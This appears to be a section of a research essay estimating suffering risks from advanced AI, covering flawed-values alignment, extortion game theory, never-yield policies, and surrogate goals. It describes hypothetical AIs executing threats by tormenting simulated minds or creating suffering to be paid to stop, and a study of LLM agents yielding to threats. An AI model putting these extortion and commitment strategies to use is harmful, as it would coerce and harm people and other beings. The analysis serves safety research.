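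In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (July 2026), Jonathan Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and David Veldran argue that discussions of AI safety pay too little attention to this kind of future. They divide the risks into human misuse, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, and they particularly emphasize the last. In their view, aligning AI with present values could make our moral blind spots permanent.

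Leighton and Veldran's examples of flawed values include an AI that expands factory farming, spreads wild animals, improves measures of success that ignore suffering, or keeps creating lives with severe chronic pain. In most of these cases, the suffering is a by-product. But the examples also include suffering that an AI creates as a strategy in a conflict, which belongs with threats, so their categories do not sort suffering by motive.

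The idea they describe as overlooked goes back to at least 2017, when Sotala and Gloor covered it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also asked whether alignment with current values would perpetuate existing moral failures. Its example was the ancient Greeks, who might have built AI with values we now consider unethical. Still, there is evidence that those who write rules for AI neglect the problem. The Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance documents rarely mention animals, and when they do, usually treat them as a resource or as part of an ecosystem.

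This kind of AI could matter more than one with alien goals. Suppose, for example, that it values sentient life and so devotes half its resources to it, and that a tenth of that half supports minds that suffer at a hundredth of the maximum density. Then f is 0.05, d is 0.01, and the product is 5 × 10^-4, about 45 times the total for the alien AI in the earlier table. Even with only a 1 in 10 chance of taking control, its expected contribution would be 5 × 10^-5 of the physical maximum, nine times that of the alien AI and five times that of the AI devoted to suffering.

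These inputs may be too pessimistic. People who neglect other beings seldom want them to suffer, and an AI with vast resources could often give such beings better lives using very little of what it had. Even a slight concern for their welfare would be enough, unless it conflicted with something the AI valued more.

Some values, however, would lead an indifferent AI to preserve suffering. If the AI wanted wilderness to stay exactly as it is, it would refuse to replace wolves and deer with painless imitations. It would keep the pain already in the forest without being sadistic, since it would have no wish to add more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends building AI whose goals can change as people recognise their moral mistakes. This would help only if people came to see preserving such suffering as a mistake and could still change the AI's goals.

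## How much suffering would come from threats that fail?

An AI that does not want suffering may still create it to carry out a threat, like the AI described earlier that torments simulated people after a rival refuses to give up territory.

Suffering from executed threats could be far more intense than that of an indifferent AI's workers, who have to stay fit for work. A threatener has limited resources and wants to use them to trouble the target as much as possible. If the target cares about all suffering, the most effective threat is the worst pain a computer can produce, so executed threats can approach optimised suffering in intensity (d close to 1). Their f is probably much smaller, because a threat only has to be large enough to make the target yield. An AI that controls everything also has nobody to threaten, unless it meets another civilisation.

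### A one-round game

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on Baumann's website, uses a simple example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
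| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, Alice has $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she doesn't. If she cares only about her own money and will never meet Bob or anyone like him again, she won't press it. Bob can work this out, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she has no reason to make the threat, and the expected harm is zero.

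The dollars stand for how much each player minds an outcome. If Alice threatened to torment simulated people, Bob's loss of $10,000 would represent how much he minds their torment.

The essay suggests three rules of thumb for when extortion works well. First, the threatener should stand to gain more than it risks, and Alice could gain $1,000 and lose $500. Second, yielding should cost the target less than the further loss it avoids, and Bob would pay $1,000 to save the other $9,000. Third, the threat should hurt the target more than it hurts the threatener, and Alice's button costs Bob 20 times what it costs her. Alice satisfies all three rules but still has no reason to press the button, so the rules can only apply to a threat that the target has some reason to believe.

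### What makes a threat worth carrying out

Alice could rig the button to go off automatically unless Bob pays by noon, and prove to him that she can't stop it. Bob then has to choose between keeping $9,000 and keeping nothing, so he pays. Her commitment makes the extortion succeed, but it doesn't lead to the threat being carried out as long as each knows what the other will do.

Executed threats become likely when Alice is unsure whether Bob will yield. If he pays with probability q, and she has committed herself to pressing the button otherwise, the threat is worth making when

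$$q \times 1000 > (1-q) \times 500$$

which is true if q is above one third. A perfectly rational Alice would therefore make a threat that had almost a two in three chance of ending in destruction. In general, if r is her possible gain divided by her possible loss, the probability of payment has to exceed 1/(1 + r).

She may even choose a demand that people often refuse. Suppose 80% of people like Bob would pay $1,000 but only 50% would pay $3,000. Asking for $1,000 earns her $700 on average, after subtracting the cost of pressing the button one time in five. Asking for $3,000 earns her $1,250 on average, although she has to press the button half the time.

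Bob can gamble as well. Refusing saves him $1,000 and puts $10,000 at risk, so he should refuse if he thinks the chance that Alice will press the button is below 10%. If she has committed to pressing it and he wrongly believes she is bluffing, he loses the $10,000.

Reputation can have the same effect as a commitment. If Alice is going to meet ten more people like Bob, and pressing the button now would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to pay $1,000, pressing it gains her $1,000 on average at a cost of $500. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, from the same website, notes that members of the mafia may earn respect by carrying out their threats. But a reputation for extortion also drives away trading partners, and the essay tentatively concludes that the effect on reputation is bad for the threatener in most cases. Yielding could also cost Bob much more than $1,000 if others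 heard about it and threatened him too.

### From a threat to expected suffering

The expected suffering from threats is the product of three probabilities and the size of the threat:

$$E_T = P(\text{threat}) \times P(\text{refusal}) \times P(\text{execution}) \times f d$$

The probability of refusal is conditional on someone having made a threat, and the probability of execution is conditional on the target having refused. The product of the three probabilities is the p used earlier for threats, which was 1 in 100 in Case A. The next table breaks that figure down using invented numbers and shows what might happen if the target adopted a policy of never yielding.

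| Situation | Threat | Refusal | Execution | f × d | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-6 |
| Target never yields, and threateners know it | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-6 |
| Target never yields, but threateners don't know it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-5 |

The probabilities depend on one another. Refusing every threat makes refusal ten times as likely as in Case A, so this policy reduces expected suffering only if it also makes threats more than ten times rarer. If threateners don't know about the policy, expected suffering is ten times higher.

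### When the threatener also wants revenge

Alice's threat would be credible without a rigged button or an audience if she wanted Bob to lose money. Very mild spite would be enough. Pressing the button after he refuses costs her $500 and him $10,000, so she gains from pressing it if she values each dollar he loses at more than five cents of her own.

Stronger spite makes the threat less useful. If s is above about 0.056, Alice would press the button even after Bob had paid, because she would enjoy the loss of his remaining $9,000 more than she would mind losing $500. Bob would then gain nothing by paying. Vengefulness doesn't have this problem, because if Alice wants to hurt only people who defy her, Bob can protect himself by giving in.

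Even spite too weak to make Alice press the button can make her more willing to risk a conflict. Macé and colleagues describe conflict as a gamble that agents take when they are unsure how the other side bargains. Spite lowers the felt cost of a fight, and it also makes winning more rewarding because the loser ends up with less. If s is 0.02, a failed threat feels to Alice like losing $300 instead of $500, and a successful one feels like gaining $1,020. A committed Alice would then make the threat if Bob had a 23% chance of paying, instead of the 33% she needed without spite.

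Because of this interaction, we can't simply add separate estimates of the harm from spite and from threats. In the one-round game, a calm Alice never presses the button, so threats without vengefulness cause no harm. A vengeful Alice who never makes a demand causes none either, because nobody defies her. Bob loses his money only if Alice makes a demand, he refuses, and she wants revenge. Adding the harm from the first two cases would give zero, which leaves out Bob's loss.

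If a vengeful Alice wants Bob to suffer, the harm she does is classed under valuing suffering. But preventing her from making demands would avert this harm just as well as removing her wish for revenge. Work on threats could therefore prevent some of the suffering classed under valuing. Similarly, work on valuing could prevent some of the suffering classed under threats, when a mild taste for cruelty persuades an agent to gamble on a threat it would otherwise not make.

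Macé and colleagues acknowledge that more spite doesn't always mean more harm. Suppose every agent demands $1,000 from Bob, and one in 20 is vengeful, but he can't tell which. His expected loss from refusing is $500, so he refuses everyone, and one time in 20 he loses everything. If one agent in five were vengeful, his expected loss from refusing would be $2,000, so he would pay everyone and nobody would press the button. In this example, revenge does the most harm when some agents are vengeful but too few to make Bob pay.

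### How much of the future could threats destroy?

Threats could cause suffering on a cosmic scale even if MacAskill is right that people rarely pursue bad things for their own sake, since a threatener chooses an outcome because someone else considers it bad. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take this danger seriously in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which examines whether groups with different values could reach an excellent future by trading. For instance, environmentalists might keep the Earth while people who want as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies. Superintelligent AI could make such deals easier by enforcing contracts that nobody can break, but it would also let a group bind itself to carry out a threat.

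In the essay's example, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that threatening to cause harm will work better than threatening to destroy or withhold something good, because it usually gives more leverage for the same resources. They also point out that extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat, because people with good values may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing.

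According to Forethought, executed threats that take up 1% of all resources and are as bad as possible reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points when good and bad things count equally. One point is the good that those resources could have produced, and the other is the harm the threats cause. If bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, the future is certainly worse than nothing, because even a perfect use of the other 99% can't make up for the harm. At a weight of 99, a perfect use of the rest would exactly offset the harm.

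These figures show the effect of 1%, not its probability. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats in any depth, and that there is little public writing on them, partly because people worry that discussing threats could encourage them. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will have 5–10% of the value it could have. This is little evidence of how likely threats are to be carried out, because the guess follows an argument in which he explicitly sets s-risks aside.

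A future that spent 1% of its resources on carrying out worst-case threats would contain a hundredth of the maximum suffering physically possible. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a future would add 10^-5 of that maximum to expected suffering, as much as the AI devoted to suffering adds in Cases A and B. This estimate is compatible with the Effective Altruism Foundation's view that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, but it depends on an invented probability.

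MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that outlawing extortion would be enough to prevent it, because existing laws against blackmail and duress don't rule out every threat to destroy something of value. For example, running a cruel farm might be legal, and it's hard to define when an offer not to open one becomes extortion. They are also unsure that all the parties would agree to a law that reliably prevented such threats, or that the law would last.

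### Policies of never yielding

The United States has a public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. If everyone could see that a target would never give in, there would be no point in threatening it. An AI might be able to prove that it would never give in by showing others its code.

But a threatener can use the same method. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's code and finds no obvious solution. The target could commit to refusing, so that the threatener gives up, or the threatener could commit to punishing refusal, so that the target gives in. If both commit before checking what the other has done, the threatener carries out the threat. Being better at prediction may even be a disadvantage, because an agent that can see its opponent's commitment has to respond to it, while an opponent that predicts less well can commit first.

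Some theories of decision-making also favour restraint by the threatener. An agent that chose its policy before knowing which side it would be on might decide never to extort anyone, since threats destroy value and it could just as easily have been the victim. If other agents reason similarly enough, its restraint makes theirs more likely. This reasoning would not persuade an agent already confident that it would always be the one making threats.

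Retaliation is another deterrent. Suppose Bob has a button that would cost Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000, and he will certainly press it if she presses hers. Her possible loss rises from $500 to $2,500, so she would need a 71% chance of payment, rather than 33%, to make the threat worthwhile. But if she presses her button anyway, Bob loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. Retaliation makes threats rarer but each failed threat more harmful, and a compassionate AI would have to find a way to retaliate that deprived its enemy of something it valued without causing suffering.

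A compassionate AI might also find it harder to refuse than a selfish one, because others would suffer if it refused. If several extortionists threaten it at once, it may be unable to satisfy them all even if it is willing to yield. According to the essay, such "threat auctions" probably would not work well, since a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse every one.

Current language models don't have a dependable policy of either kind. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran preliminary tests for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* and found that some models seemed inclined never to give in. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. An example of a pointless threat is one to spend money on something the user did not care about. The researchers had to write more elaborate instructions before they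 could run their main experiment.

### Bargaining that avoids waste

Almost any deal would leave both players better off than the outcome in which Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that everyone involved would prefer. It is puzzling that rational agents ever fight such conflicts, and more capable AIs might be better at avoiding them.

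One cause is private information. Alice may know how little she would lose by pressing the button, while Bob can only guess, and each has a reason to exaggerate. AIs could solve this by revealing the facts. Revealing everything might expose a weakness, but the Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests two AIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the originals needed to reach a deal. Each side would still have to check that the copy it received was genuine.

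Honest disclosure and reliable promises would not prevent every conflict. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* lists two causes that would remain. Agents may fail to coordinate, for example by committing to different settlements, or they may want conflict because of preferences such as spite. Disclosure could also come too late, because AIs competing for power early on might consider technology for cooperation too risky to adopt.

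Conflicts between humans and AIs could be harder to settle than conflicts between AIs. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are likely because people have trouble measuring what an AI can do and understanding how it works. It also argues that promises are likely to be unreliable. For example, if one side is rapidly gaining power, the other has little reason to trust a deal that the first will soon be strong enough to break.

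### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make threats harmless when they fail. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that decides to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Anyone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If the threat fails and is carried out, the sphere gets made and the agent stays alive. Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

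A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, because the agent may still hand over resources to prevent the sphere. Ideally the agent would be exactly as easy to extort as before. If the goal made threats less profitable, threateners could have a reason to punish agents for adopting it, and they would aim the punishment at something those agents really cared about.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested the idea on language-model agents in 101 invented scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company demands a fee from a restaurant owner. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours or, in another version, to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted the agent to be as likely to yield to the second threat as to the first.

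Instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts. In the first, the model judged whether the threat was to burn money. In the second, it translated such a threat into an ordinary one, and in the third, it responded to the translation alone. Separating the prompts mattered because a model might yield less often if its prompt revealed that the threat was harmless. The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' decisions by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models.

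The results are encouraging evidence that an AI can have such a goal, but they don't show that threateners would target it. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, already an old model, and their agents could only yield or refuse. No scenario included a threatener choosing between targets. Since the agents were meant to care equally about both targets, a threatener would have no particular reason to choose the harmless one.

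Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a surrogate goal may not be credible, because people infer what an agent values from what it does. An agent that spends nothing on preventing platinum spheres doesn't seem to care whether they exist. It could spend resources to prove that it cares, but this would waste some of what the surrogate goal was meant to protect. An AI whose goals others could inspect might avoid the problem.

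Private information can also lead a threatener back to the original target. Alice might know that attacking Bob's real interests would cost her only $400, while burning money would cost $500. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this case, where the hidden costs might include damage to the threatener's reputation or the reactions of third parties. Bob could make the surrogate goal a more attractive target, but this would weaken his bargaining position.

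Surrogate goals are more complicated for groups. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere affects only her. The relatives would need surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their real interests, and it's unclear how a large number of agents could agree on them.

Yudkowsky's objection to decoys, described earlier, also applies here, because an AI might remove a goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. Baumann thinks designers can overcome this, for instance by making the AI want to keep the goal for its own sake.

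Whether a surrogate goal works against an agent that wants revenge depends on the kind of revenge it wants. A purely spiteful agent might be content to make the sphere, because doing so would frustrate the target. An agent that wanted the target to suffer would have little reason to make it, unless seeing it caused the target real distress. Surrogate goals are therefore most promising against calm threateners. If they made nine in ten of the threats in Case A harmless, the contribution from executed threats would fall from 5 × 10^-6 to 5 × 10^-7, the same as the contribution from indifference in that case.

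### Does hating suffering invite threats?

In the 2017 discussion mentioned earlier, Christiano asked whether civilisations that hate suffering increase it by attracting threats or reduce it by using their influence to prevent it. He guessed that mature ones reduce it on balance, though he said he had not thought about the question very much. He thought that immature civilisations probably create much of the incentive for threats while having almost no influence, and that a sensible mature civilisation would add very little to that incentive.

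If his guess is wrong, people who hate suffering could make things worse by gaining power. Even if it is right, he thought they might do more good by spreading a strong commitment to resist extortion than by spreading concern for suffering.

The number of powerful agents that hate suffering also matters. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that if many do, a threat to create suffering goes against the values of all of them, and they may join forces against the threatener. The threatener may even be one of them, and would then hurt itself by carrying out the threat. But spreading a value also makes threateners more likely to target it instead of other people's values, and the essay does not settle which effect is stronger.

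People who care about suffering can also prevent it through trade. *Convergence and Compromise* describes how a minority who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds better. Its present-day example of moral trade is paying to set a caged bird free. But a market for ending suffering can encourage people to create more of it, as when hunters trap birds for Buddhists to release. An AI might similarly start painful simulations so that somebody would pay it to stop.

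Whether concern for suffering is worth this risk depends on how much suffering comes from indifference. In Case B, preventing 1% of the suffering from indifference would offset a doubling of the harm from executed threats. In Case A, preventing all of it would offset only a 10% increase in that harm.
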